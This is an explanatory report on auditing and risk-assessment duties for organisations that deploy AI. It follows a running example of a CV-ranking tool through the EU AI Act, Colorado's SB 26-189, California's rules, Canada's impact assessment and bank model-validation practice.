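# Audit and reporting duties for organisations that deploy AI, and the evidence that they work

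## What an AI audit is and what it is for

In an AI audit, people who did not build an AI system check the system, or an organisation that builds or uses it, against stated criteria. Audits are routine in finance, health care and food safety but newer in AI, where researchers, companies and lawmakers use the word for quite different activities.

Suppose an employer gets more job applications than its recruiters can read. It buys an AI tool that scores each CV and ranks the applicants, and its recruiters read only the CVs at the top of the list. The employer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the AI system in its own work. The software company that built the tool is the developer. The applicants are the people affected; they have no contract with the developer and usually never see their scores. The regulator is the public body that enforces the law on hiring, such as the Equal Employment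 Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination in the United States. The auditor is whoever checks the tool, regardless of who asked for the check.

Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that AI screening can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain. If so, an employer's assurance that its tool is fair is weak evidence, and an outside check can add to it.

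### The parts of an audit

An audit has a subject, stated criteria, evidence, a judgement and a reader. In the hiring case, the subject is the current version of the ranking tool, as this employer uses it. One criterion might be that women advance at no less than four-fifths of the rate of men. The evidence is last year's applicant records, which show each person's sex and whether the tool advanced them. The judgement is whether the tool met the criterion. The reader is someone who took no part in the audit and has a decision to make, such as an applicant, a board member or an official at the EEOC.

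Published definitions agree on most of this but differ in strictness. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) surveys 341 academic audit studies, as well as work by journalists, regulators, law firms and consultants. It defines an audit as any independent assessment of a named target against stated expectations, with accountability as the aim. Independence here means only that the assessors work separately from the engineers, so a team inside the same company can qualify. A paper that measures the fairness of a hypothetical model does not count as an audit, because it has no real target. *Impact Matters!* (2026), which proposes a method for auditing AI projects on sustainability and public interest, uses this definition word for word.

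*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) defines an audit more strictly, using financial auditing as its model. The criteria must be public and precise enough for the auditor to reach an unambiguous opinion on each one. The auditor must have accredited training and no conflict of interest, and at least part of the result must be made public. A journalist's outside test of the hiring tool is useful and counts as an audit under the first definition, but not under this one, because she had no formal access. The wide definition suits anyone who wants to know what helps uncover faults, but the narrow one is better for a law that makes employers buy audits, because the law has to specify what they must buy.

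Four neighbouring activities lack one or more of the parts, or add something to them.

- An impact assessment is the organisation's own written forecast of whom the system could harm and how it will limit the harm. The employer might write one before it switches the tool on. It typically ends in a ranked list of risks, where an audit ends in a finding that the tool passes or fails.
- A model evaluation measures some property of a system, for instance how well the tool's scores predict later job performance. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for audits of the companies that build the most capable AI, separate evaluation in this sense from verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true. An audit may use both. A benchmark score alone, with no criterion and nobody who vouches for it, is not yet an audit.
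- A certification is a formal statement that something meets a standard, and it normally rests on an audit. The standard matters a good deal here. ISO/IEC 42006:2025, as *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) describes it, lays down who may audit and certify AI *management systems*, meaning an organisation's arrangements for running its AI. An employer could hold such a certificate while its ranking tool did badly by women.
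- In an inspection, the examiner is a public authority with legal powers. It can demand records and punish a refusal. A hired auditor has the access that the contract gives and no power to order a repair.

Much of what is called AI auditing does not meet even the loose definition. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a scoping review of audits that examine whole AI systems, found that most had no external, independent auditor and that fewer than 5 per cent cited an established standard or certification. More than 66 per cent of the audits were concepts or proposals, so these figures describe a young research literature more than commercial practice.

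### Who does the auditing

The employer's own staff can audit the tool, provided they do not report to the team that runs it. These internal auditors can see the data and question colleagues, and trade secrets stay inside the organisation. The organisation, however, chooses the standard and decides whether to disclose the findings. *AI Auditing* (Farley and Lansang, 2025) describes a case at Amazon that shows both the strength and the weakness. In 2015 an internal review stopped a CV-screening system that discriminated, which is what an internal audit is for. But Amazon disclosed no standard for the review, and outsiders had no way to hold the company to one.

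A contracted third-party auditor is an outside firm hired by the deployer or developer. It gets more access than an uninvited outsider and is more independent than an employee. But it also wants to be hired again, and the question of who pays the auditor comes up throughout AI auditing.

Uninvited auditors are journalists, academics and campaigners who test a system without asking the company. The company cannot soften their findings, but it can block their access. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on the platform, citing a breach of its terms of service. Even with access, uninvited auditors can usually do no more than black-box testing. For example, they can submit a CV to a hiring system and see the result, but they must guess how the system produced it.

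The labels for these three groups are a trap, because authors use the same words for different people.

| Who checks the tool | Birhane and colleagues | Farley and Lansang | *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation's own staff | Internal | Internal | Internal |
| A firm the organisation hires | Internal | External | External if strong safeguards against conflicts of interest apply, otherwise internal |
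| Outsiders nobody invited | External | Third-party | "Critical third party audits", not audits in the usual sense |

"External audit" may mean an audit by journalists in one paper and by paid consultants in another. A finding that journalists' audits force companies to change is therefore weak evidence that laws relying on paid consultants will do the same.

### System, procedures and outcomes

Audits can also examine different things. An audit of the *system* tests the tool. The auditor might submit pairs of CVs that are identical except for a man's or a woman's name, and compare the scores. An audit of *procedures* examines whether anybody tested the tool before the employer bought it, who may override a ranking, and where complaints go. An audit of *outcomes in use* checks which of the past year's real applicants advanced.

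A clean result on one is weak evidence about the others. The tool may score paired CVs identically and still rank women lower in practice, because it marks down career breaks and more of the women have them. An employer with excellent paperwork may be using a poor tool, and a good outcome last year may have depended on recruiters ignoring the rankings. Brundage and colleagues call the mistake of judging the whole from one convenient part an "abstraction error". They write about AI developers and exclude deployers, but one of their points applies directly to the employer. If the ranking tool runs on another company's general-purpose model, an audit of the employer is fully credible only if someone has audited that model too.

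An auditor can run the tests itself, which *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* calls direct assessment. In indirect verification, the employer or developer runs the tests and the auditor checks the evidence. Indirect verification is cheaper at scale for organisations that already have internal auditors, but it leaves more room for rubber-stamping because the party under audit produces the evidence.

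An update to the model or a change in the applicant pool can make any of these findings misleading within weeks. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions it depends on and to expire when they no longer hold.

### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

A bias audit compares a system's outcomes across groups such as sexes or races. In hiring, this usually requires only simple arithmetic. A group's *selection rate* is the share of its applicants whom the tool advances. Its *impact ratio* is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group.

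Say 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the impact ratio for women is

$$\frac{40/100}{50/100} = 0.8.$$

Under the *four-fifths rule*, a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. This tool's ratio is exactly 0.8, so it passes. If it had advanced 39 women, the ratio would have been 0.78.

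One applicant's result should not matter that much, and samples this small can easily mislead. If the tool actually advanced men and women at the same 45 per cent rate, chance would still produce a gap of ten or more people between the groups about one time in six. With 1,000 applicants of each sex, chance would almost never produce the same ratio. The ratio also counts only successes. A lenient tool that advances 95 of 100 men and 80 of 100 women scores 0.84 and passes, though it rejects women four times as often as men.

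The ratio also does not show whether a gap is justified, so a low ratio is a reason to investigate further. According to Burrows, the test under the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is whether a screening device measures what the job requires. An article on Mondaq explains that under the federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, in force since 1978, an employer whose procedure has an adverse impact must carry out a formal validation study to show that the procedure relates to the job.

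In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's reading of the law on disparate impact, meaning practices that disadvantage one group more than others whatever the employer intended, is unconstitutional, and it named the Uniform Guidelines as part of the problem. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected final action in November 2026 to rescind the interpretive parts of the guidelines. The rescission would take effect in January 2027 and would not change how other agencies use the guidelines. The arithmetic does not depend on the guidelines. New York City's law on hiring tools, for example, requires bias audits on the city's own authority.

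### Five aims and the chains behind them

People who favour audits expect several benefits from them. Each benefit depends on a different sequence of events, so an audit can deliver one without delivering the others.

For an audit to get a fault fixed, the auditor must examine the part of the system where the fault lies, with a method that would reveal it. The finding must then reach somebody able to act, who in hiring is often the developer and not the employer who commissioned the audit. That party must make a change that works. Brundage and colleagues cite cases that got as far as a repair, in which testing by two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety problems that developers dealt with before release. Birhane and colleagues surveyed a much wider field and found that only some audits led to the accountability they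 sought. A researcher can test detection by planting a known fault and counting how many auditors catch it. In hiring, a researcher can test the later steps by comparing the impact ratio before the audit with the ratio after the repair, on new applicants.

The prospect of an audit can deter carelessness if an employer believes that the audit would expose sloppy work and that exposure would be worse than the effort of taking care. Brundage and colleagues suggest that developers who anticipate review may invest in safeguards earlier, which is plausible but is a prediction. Where audits are voluntary, employers can also have a reason to avoid them. Cathy O'Neil, who founded an auditing firm, has said that would-be clients most often turn her down on the advice of their lawyers, because if she found a problem they could not fix, they could no longer deny knowing about it. Counting the faults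 that audits find cannot measure deterrence, since a perfect deterrent would leave none to find. Better evidence would come from comparing employers covered by an audit duty with similar employers who are not, or the same employers before and after lawmakers announce the duty.

**Informing the people affected.** An applicant can use an audit only if the employer publishes it and she finds it in time, understands it and has a choice to make, such as whether to ask for a human review, apply elsewhere or file a complaint. But *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* reports that most auditing efforts publish neither results nor procedures, often because of confidentiality agreements with the client. Publishing audits can also make faults harder to find, because staff may speak more freely to an auditor whose report stays private. If published audits do help applicants, those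 who see a poor result should behave differently from those who see a good one, and people should start to cite audit reports in their complaints. Page views alone would not show that applicants had used an audit.

Audit reports might help regulators decide which employers to inspect, since no agency can inspect them all. For that, the reports have to reach the agency, be accurate, and use methods similar enough to compare employers. The agency also needs staff to read them and the power to respond. *Required Evaluations* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), supports compulsory independent evaluation where the risk warrants it, partly as a check on false claims by companies. It also records the objections that standards are scarce and that costs fall hardest on small firms; one business group put the price of an audit at hundreds of thousands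 of dollars. The lack of standards is the more serious objection here, because reports that follow no common standard are hard to compare. Evidence that the reports help regulators would be investigations that began with an audit report and found violations more often than those the agency opened at random. It would also help if the agency's own re-tests agreed with the auditors' results.

**Building justified trust.** Brundage and colleagues want audits to give buyers, insurers and the public confidence that the facts support. An employer choosing between two ranking tools could then rely on a shared audit instead of running its own tests, and careful developers would no longer lose sales to careless ones making the same claims more cheaply. These benefits depend on how often faulty tools pass. Suppose 80 out of 100 tools are sound. A strict auditor who passes 95 per cent of the sound tools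 and 10 per cent of the faulty ones passes 78 tools, of which 97 per cent are sound. A lenient auditor who passes the same share of sound tools but 90 per cent of the faulty ones passes 94, of which 81 per cent are sound, so a buyer would do almost as well picking from the original 100 at random. Testing whether audits build justified trust therefore means checking whether tools that pass later cause less trouble than tools that fail, and whether buyers trust strict auditors more than lenient ones. A survey showing that audits reassure people is not enough, because a lenient auditor could reassure them too.

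*Audit washing* is the use of a weak or narrow audit to make a system look safer or fairer than anyone has shown it to be. Farley and Lansang trace it to cherry-picked tests and selective publication, and warn that it can divert attention from the harm the audit was meant to reduce. In their example, HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, released selected findings from a limited audit, and critics called the exercise a publicity stunt. The employer in the running case could do the same without making a false statement, by advertising an "independent bias audit" that compared men with women but did not examine race, age or disability. Applicants could not tell what the audit had left out unless the employer also published the criteria.

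## Duties to assess risk internally and report to regulators

Most of the legal duties on deployers do not involve an outside auditor. The organisation assesses its own system, keeps records and sometimes reports its findings to a regulator. Outside auditors also depend on these records, because they cannot check past decisions that the organisation did not log.

### One system over a year

The employer from the first section wants an AI tool to rank its job applicants. The figures in this example are invented, and few laws require every step.

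In January the personnel department enters the tool in the company's inventory of AI systems. It then writes an impact assessment, in which it warns that the tool may mark down people with career breaks. To test this, the company's analysts run the tool on last year's applicants and find that the impact ratio for women is 0.72. The developer reduces the weight on unbroken employment, a second test gives 0.88, and the personnel director approves the tool for use from March.

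Two recruiters have authority to override the rankings, and each month they read 50 low-ranked CVs chosen at random. The tool logs every score and the software version that produced it, and an analyst calculates the impact ratio each month. In July the ratio drops to 0.65, two weeks after the developer sent an update. The company stops using the tool, reports the problem, and has recruiters read the CVs that the new version ranked low. The company goes back to the old version in August.

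In October the internal auditors review the whole arrangement and find that the recruiters spent about 12 seconds on each sampled CV and almost never changed a ranking, so the human oversight promised in the assessment barely exists. In December management decides whether to keep the tool.

| Step | Document | Main readers |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Entry with purpose, developer and responsible manager | Managers, internal auditors |
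| Assessment before use | Impact assessment | The director who approves the tool; under some laws, a regulator |
| Testing | Test report | The same director, the developer |
| Human oversight | Instructions and names of reviewers | Recruiters |
| Logging | Log of scores, versions and overrides | Analysts; investigators after a complaint |
| Monitoring | Monthly figures | Personnel department |
| Incident | Incident report | The developer; under some laws, a regulator |
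| Internal audit | Audit report | The board's audit committee |
| Yearly review | Revised assessment and a decision | Senior management |

Applicants do not read any of these documents, and a regulator normally sees at most two. The laws below differ in which documents they require and which ones the organisation must show to others.

### Deployers' duties under the EU AI Act

Most duties in the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, concern "high-risk" systems, which include tools for hiring, credit scoring and deciding who gets public benefits. Those duties were to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It came into force six days before the original start date, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment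 and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates. The postponed chapters include Articles 26 and 27, which contain the main duties of deployers.

Article 26, as adopted in 2024, requires the employer to use the tool according to the developer's instructions and to have trained people with real authority oversee it. Any input data the employer controls must be relevant and sufficiently representative. The employer must monitor the tool, keep the automatic logs for at least six months, and tell its workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. It must also tell applicants when it uses such a system to help decide about them. Public authorities must also register their use in an EU database.

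The article does not require the employer to calculate impact ratios or carry out an internal audit. It ties monitoring to the developer's instructions, so an employer given vague instructions could comply and still miss the July problem. Checking for racial bias also requires data on race, which EU data protection law restricts. The Omnibus eases this restriction somewhat. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias.

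Article 27 also requires some deployers to complete a *fundamental rights impact assessment* before they first use a system. They are public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to judge creditworthiness or to set prices for life and health insurance. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. The duty therefore applies to a city council that uses AI to rank job applicants, but not to a private employer that uses the same tool.

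The assessment has six parts:

- the process in which the deployer will use the system
- how long and how often it will use the system
- the kinds of people likely to be affected
- the specific harms they might suffer
- how human oversight will work
- what the deployer will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain

The deployer then sends the results to the market surveillance authority (the national regulator for the Act), using a template from the EU's AI Office. It does not need the authority's approval to go ahead. It can reuse an earlier assessment for a similar case and build on the data protection impact assessment that EU privacy law requires for much automated decision-making. If the facts change, it must update the assessment.

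Under the 2024 text, breaches of Article 26 can cost up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. Article 27 is not among the articles that carry this fine, so the penalty for a missing rights assessment depends on national law.

#### Serious incidents

A *serious incident* under the Act is a malfunction or other event that leads to death, to serious harm to health, property or the environment, to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or to a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A deployer that identifies one must immediately inform the developer, and then the importer or distributor and the authority. Under Article 73, the developer must report to the authority as soon as it establishes a likely causal link between the system and the incident, and no later than 15 days after it or the deployer learns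 of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a critical infrastructure failure. Article 73 is not in the postponed chapters, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are postponed.

The duty to report is easier to apply to a death than to discrimination. A drop in the employer's impact ratio to 0.65 is a reason to investigate, but someone still has to conclude that the tool broke the law. The employer and the developer make that judgement first, and both would rather not report.

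### Colorado replaces its impact assessments with notices

Colorado's 2024 act, SB 24-205, would have required private deployers to do much of what the employer did in the example, but it never took effect. According to Morrison Foerster (2026), the governor signed its replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, before the original was due to start on 30 June. The new law replaces duties of care, risk assessments and reports to the attorney general with notices and limited consumer rights (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

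| Duty of the deployer | 2024 act | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Yes | Dropped |
| Risk-management programme | Yes | Dropped |
| Impact assessment | Every year, and within 90 days of a substantial change | Dropped |
| Yearly check for discrimination | Yes | Dropped |
| Report to the attorney general | Within 90 days of finding discrimination | Dropped |
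| Notice before the decision | Yes | Kept; a prominent public notice is enough |
| Notice after an adverse decision | Yes | Kept, with a new 30-day limit |
| Correction of wrong data | Yes | Kept |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | Kept, if commercially reasonable, with a new definition |
| Records | Impact assessments, for three years | Proof of compliance, for three years |

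The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* defines human review more strictly than usual. The reviewer must have training and the authority to overrule the decision, must consider the primary evidence, and must not "default to the system output". The recruiters who spent 12 seconds on a CV would probably not meet this standard. The bill also requires developers to tell deployers about material updates, which would have alerted the employer in July.

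But the new law gives rights to individuals, and a low impact ratio can be detected only by comparing many decisions. A rejected applicant can have a wrong employment date corrected, but not her score. She will not learn from her notice how other women fared, and the employer is no longer required to check.

Ordinary discrimination law fills part of the gap. SB 26-189 confirms that deployers and developers can be liable under it, divides fault between them, and voids contract terms that shift one party's liability for its own discrimination onto the other. An employer that cannot shift its liability to its supplier has a reason to test the supplier's tool, even without a duty to do so.

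#### The attorney general's rules

The law leaves much of the detail to the attorney general, who must adopt rules by 1 January 2027. The August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (Colorado Department of Law, 2026), would make employers give specific reasons for a rejection, and a reference to "internal standards" would not be enough. If a score was one of the main reasons, the notice would have to disclose it. In one of the draft's examples, an unsuccessful candidate is told that an automated score counted as much as the interviewers' scores.

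An interim draft followed on 6 October. It presumes that a tool influenced a decision if the output was about the person, the decision-maker saw it, and the decision agreed with it. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, objects that this presumption would cover a careful recruiter who reached the same conclusion independently, so the test penalises accurate tools. He is right that agreement does not prove influence, but the employer can rebut the presumption with evidence of an independent review. Without some such presumption, any employer could escape the law by saying that its recruiters had made up their own minds.

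Crenshaw also wants at least 12 months between the final rules and the first obligations. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page lists the formal hearing for 26 October, which leaves businesses little time to read the final rules before January. The privacy group EPIC and two other consumer organisations asked for stronger rules at the same hearing.

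#### The xAI lawsuit

In April 2026 xAI, which develops the Grok models, sued to block the 2024 act. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026) summarises xAI's claims, which include free speech and equal protection. The US government joined the case on xAI's side, arguing that a duty to watch for disparities and correct them pushes deployers to adjust their systems by race and sex.

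The attorney general agreed to pause enforcement, and Magistrate Judge Chung (2026), in *Minute Order*, barred him from enforcing the act "or any legislation replacing" it for violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI must file that request within 28 days of the final rules, and the docket showed none by mid-November. xAI can also amend its complaint, and may need to, because the legislature has dropped many of the duties it challenged.

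SB 26-189 will bind deployers from 1 January 2027, but the attorney general will be unable to act on violations for some time, and individuals cannot sue under it. Once he can act, he must normally give offenders 60 days to fix a violation, a requirement that expires in 2030. For the first year, the legislature gave his department $46,190 for the law, assuming it needs 0.4 of a full-time post, which is enough to answer some complaints but hardly enough to inspect the state's employers.

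### California's risk assessments

California still requires written risk assessments. Its privacy regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency, completed rules in 2025 that require a business to assess the risks before it uses automated technology for a significant decision about someone, such as whether to hire them. Businesses that were already using the technology this way before 2026 have until 31 December 2027 to complete the assessment. Separate duties on notices and opt-outs start on 1 January 2027.

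The business must state its purpose in specific terms and describe the personal data it uses, the logic of the system, the benefits, the possible harms and its safeguards. It must also say whether it will go ahead, and name the people who reviewed and approved the assessment. The stated goal of the assessment is to restrict or prohibit processing whose privacy risks outweigh its benefits. The business must review the assessment at least every three years and update it within 45 days of a material change.

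From April 2028 a business must send the regulator yearly information, including how many assessments it carried out, but not the assessments themselves. An executive must attest to this information under penalty of perjury. The agency or the state's attorney general can demand the full reports, which the business must hand over within 30 days. This system requires little work from the agency, but the number of assessments doesn't show how good they are, so its effectiveness depends largely on how often officials ask for the full reports.

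California's rules also cover fewer systems than Colorado's. They apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of roughly $28 million, while Colorado's apply to organisations of any size, including nonprofits (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). California's rules also cover a technology only if it replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. A human counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision.

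In the ranking tool example, recruiters read the CVs at the top of the list, so a person is involved in choosing among those applicants. Nobody reads the CVs at the bottom, so the ranking in effect determines the outcome for those applicants. Having someone glance at every CV would not exempt the employer from the rules, because a glance would not meet the test for involvement.

California also requires businesses to let people opt out of automated decisions or appeal to a human. According to Zweifel-Keegan, hiring tools are exempt if the employer uses them only to assess ability to do the job and they work for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. An employer that wants the exemption therefore needs evidence that its tool works, which gives it a stronger incentive to test than a general instruction to consider risks would.

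### Canada's scored questionnaire

Since April 2020, Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has required federal departments to complete an *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* before they put an automated decision system into production. The assessment is an online questionnaire with more than 80 questions, used to score the system's risks. Some questions concern risk, such as whether a decision is reversible or whether the people affected are especially vulnerable. Others concern mitigation, such as consultation and checks on data quality.

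Each answer carries points. The risk points, as a percentage of the maximum, give a raw score $r$, and the mitigation points give a percentage $m$ in the same way. The final score is

$$
s =
\begin{cases}
r & \text{if } m < 80,\\
0.85\,r & \text{if } m \geq 80.
\end{cases}
$$

A final score up to 25 per cent puts the system at level I, up to 50 at level II, up to 75 at level III, and anything higher at level IV. At level II and above, the department must get a review by outside experts or another form of peer review. At levels III and IV, a human must make the final decision. Level IV systems also need approval from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees government spending and administration.

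Suppose a department's system has a raw score of 55. If its mitigation score is 79, its final score stays at 55, which is level III, and an official must make each final decision. If its mitigation score is 80, its final score falls to about 47, which is level II, and the system may decide alone. The people who want to use the system fill in the answers, so near the threshold they have a strong reason to answer in their own favour.

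Still, a score is easier to dispute than a paragraph that describes the risk as "moderate", because departments must publish the results and an outsider can see which answer produced the lower level. The scheme also attaches consequences to the assessment, whereas an Article 27 assessment can describe severe risks without triggering any extra safeguard.

### How banks check their models

American banks have been checking their own systems for longer. In 2011 two of their supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued guidance known as SR 11-7. It covered *models*, meaning quantitative methods that turn data into estimates, such as the chance that a borrower will default. It asked banks to keep an inventory of their models and divide responsibility for them among three groups.

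A bank's developers build a model, test it and document it well enough for someone unfamiliar with it to understand how it works and where it fails. Validators, who took no part in building the model and gain nothing from its approval, then look for problems with it. Internal auditors check that the validation took place on time, that the validators were independent and competent, and that somebody acted on the findings, but they do not repeat the validation. Models that the bank buys need validation too, even if the seller keeps the code secret.

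Under the 2011 guidance, validators examined whether a model's design and assumptions made sense, monitored whether it continued to work as conditions changed, and compared its predictions with what happened. If a model gives each of 10,000 borrowers a 2 per cent chance of default, about 200 should default. If 350 do, the bank has to respond, whether the model is wrong or the economy has changed.

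The guidance called the aim *effective challenge*, and said that it depends on incentives, competence and influence. In 2012, JPMorgan Chase had a separate model review group, but it lacked the influence to insist on proper tests. The bank's investment office wanted a new model for measuring the risk of a large portfolio of credit derivatives, and the reviewers approved it in January after limited testing. The bank's own inquiry later found that they had been under pressure to approve it quickly. The model ran on spreadsheets that staff updated by copying and pasting, and one formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made the risk look smaller. The portfolio lost more than $6 billion that year, mostly because of bad trades rather than the model's flaws.

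Three differences make the bank system hard to copy for hiring. A bad credit model costs the bank money, while a ranking tool that wrongly rejects women costs mainly the women. Examiners from the supervisory agencies regularly inspect large banks and can ask for validation reports, whereas few employers ever meet an inspector. And a bank eventually learns whether its borrowers repaid, but an employer never learns how the people it rejected would have done. (Banks have the same blind spot for applicants they refuse.)

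The supervisors have also worried that banks may do more checking than they need to. In October 2025 the OCC told community banks that they did not have to validate every model each year and could match the effort to their size and risks.

### Keeping internal auditors independent

Internal auditors are employees, so their independence depends largely on who can dismiss them, cut their budget or narrow their work. The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, set standards that took effect in January 2025. Under them, the head of internal audit reports to the board, which approves the function's mandate and budget and has a say in hiring and removing the head. An executive may handle daily administration, but should not be able to stop an audit.

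The standards also require auditors to wait at least 12 months before auditing an activity they were responsible for. This would apply to a former recruiter who helped choose the ranking tool. An outside assessor must review the internal audit function at least once every five years.

These rules protect auditors from the managers they audit, but less well from the organisation as a whole. Reporting directly to the board helps little if the board would rather not know about a problem. Auditors trained in finance may also lack the skills to question a machine-learning model, and then they tend to check whether the paperwork is complete. Many small deployers have no internal audit function, and none of the deployer duties in Article 26 or SB 26-189 would require them to create one.

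### The paperwork objection

The most common criticism of self-assessment is that it becomes form-filling. The person writing the assessment usually wants the project to go ahead, the template encourages them to answer every question, and a regulator with little time can more easily check that a document exists than that it is true. The sociologist Lauren Edelman, who studied how American employers responded to civil rights law, described a similar pattern as *symbolic compliance*. Employers created policies and offices that looked like compliance, and courts came to accept these as evidence of compliance, whether or not they reduced discrimination.

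Organisations may not produce the required documents at all. In 2023 Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho, in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, checked how far the US federal government had carried out 45 binding requirements from two executive orders and a statute on AI. They could verify fewer than 40 per cent from public information. Some agencies may have complied without publishing evidence of it, and the requirements went well beyond risk assessment, so the figure is at best a rough guide to how often organisations carry out risk-assessment duties.

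A duty to plan can make managers look at things they would otherwise ignore, and there is some evidence of this from pollution control. Several US states required factories to study their use of toxic chemicals and write plans to reduce it, but didn't require them to carry out the plans. Lori Bennear's 2007 paper *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* compared about 31,000 plants in states with and without such laws, and found that plants under a planning duty cut their toxic releases by more.

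The comparison is limited because the factories already had to report their toxic releases to the federal government every year. Even if a manager wrote an empty plan, the manager and the neighbours would still see the plant's figure in the next report. An employer's impact assessment cannot be checked against a similar figure unless the law also requires the employer to measure outcomes. If the ranking tool's assessment predicts an impact ratio above 0.8 and the employer must record the actual ratio each month, an internal auditor can quickly compare the two.

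## Duties to hire an outside auditor

Few laws require a deployer to hire an outside auditor for its AI systems. The deployer duties in the EU's AI Act, Colorado's SB 26-189 and California's rules on risk assessments do not. Canada comes closer by requiring federal departments to get a peer review of any system at level II or above, but the reviewer can come from another government body.

New York City and the EU each require one narrow group of deployers to hire an outside auditor. The city requires employers to obtain a yearly bias audit of certain hiring and promotion tools, though an employer in Chicago or Madrid can use the same tools without an outside audit. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to pay for a yearly audit of their compliance with the act.

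Other schemes apply to developers or are voluntary. A deployer usually encounters them as a mark on a product or a certificate in a sales brochure.

| | New York City's hiring law | Digital Services Act | EU notified bodies | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | A hiring or promotion tool | A very large platform or search engine | A developer's AI system and quality management | An organisation's arrangements for managing AI | Six AI companies' safety controls |
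| Criteria | Impact ratios, with no pass mark | The platform's legal duties | The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems | The standard and the organisation's own policies | Whether the controls work as intended |
| Who chooses and pays | Employer or developer | Platform | Developer, with exceptions | The organisation | The company |
| Guaranteed access | None | Data, premises and answers to questions | Documents and data; the model as a last resort | Records, sites and staff within the agreed scope | None stated |
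| Who sees the report | The public sees a summary | Regulators; the public sees an edited version | The developer | The organisation; others see the certificate | A committee of the board |
| After a bad result | The employer may keep using the tool | The platform must act on the advice or explain why not | No certificate, so no lawful sale | No certificate until the organisation corrects serious faults | The committee oversees repairs; no penalty |

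In all five schemes, the company under audit or its supplier normally chooses and pays the auditor. The consequences of a bad result vary much more. A notified body, an outside certifier approved by a national authority, can keep a system off the EU market by refusing a certificate. A New York employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.5 can publish the figure and keep using the tool, although rejected applicants may still sue under discrimination law.

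### How developers assess their own systems in the EU

In a *conformity assessment*, a developer shows that a high-risk system meets the AI Act's requirements before selling it or putting it into use. The requirements cover risk management, training data, technical documentation, logging, instructions for deployers, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. For stand-alone systems such as the ranking tool, the duty starts in December 2027.

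No outsider has to take part in the assessment of the ranking tool. Its developer follows a procedure called *internal control*, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces from the Act:

1. The developer verifies that its quality management system, meaning its procedures for designing, testing and monitoring AI, meets the Act's requirements.
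2. It examines the tool's technical documentation to judge whether the tool complies.
3. It verifies that its design and development process, and its plan for monitoring the tool after sale, match the documentation.

The developer then signs a declaration of conformity, registers the tool in an EU database and applies the CE mark, which toys and phone chargers also carry.

Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, developers assess their own systems ("internal control") in seven of the eight fields on the Act's list of stand-alone high-risk systems. These seven include employment, education, credit scoring, policing and border control. According to the European Commission's *Recital 125*, EU lawmakers limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase" because professional certifiers have their experience in product safety, while stand-alone AI poses different kinds of risk.

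The Commission can later extend outside assessment to the other seven fields. Before doing so, it must consider how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have the capacity. The first will be hard to judge, because a poor self-assessment normally comes to light only when a regulator, a deployer or an injured person investigates. Notified bodies could reassess a random sample of self-assessed systems and count how often they disagree with the original assessment.

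### When a notified body takes part

Biometric systems, such as face recognition in public places, are the exception on the list. Their developers may still choose internal control if they have fully applied *harmonised standards*, the technical standards that the EU accepts as a way of meeting the law, or specifications that the Commission has issued in their place. A developer that has applied neither in full must go to a notified body. Whether an outsider examines a face-recognition system therefore depends partly on the progress of standards committees.

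AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, is assessed under the procedure for that product. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that a manufacturer does not need a notified body merely because its product contains high-risk AI. The manufacturer may assess the product itself if the product law allows self-assessment under harmonised standards and the standards or specifications it applies also cover all the AI requirements. When a notified body does assess such a product, the Omnibus adds periodic audits after approval and a review of the developer's quality management.

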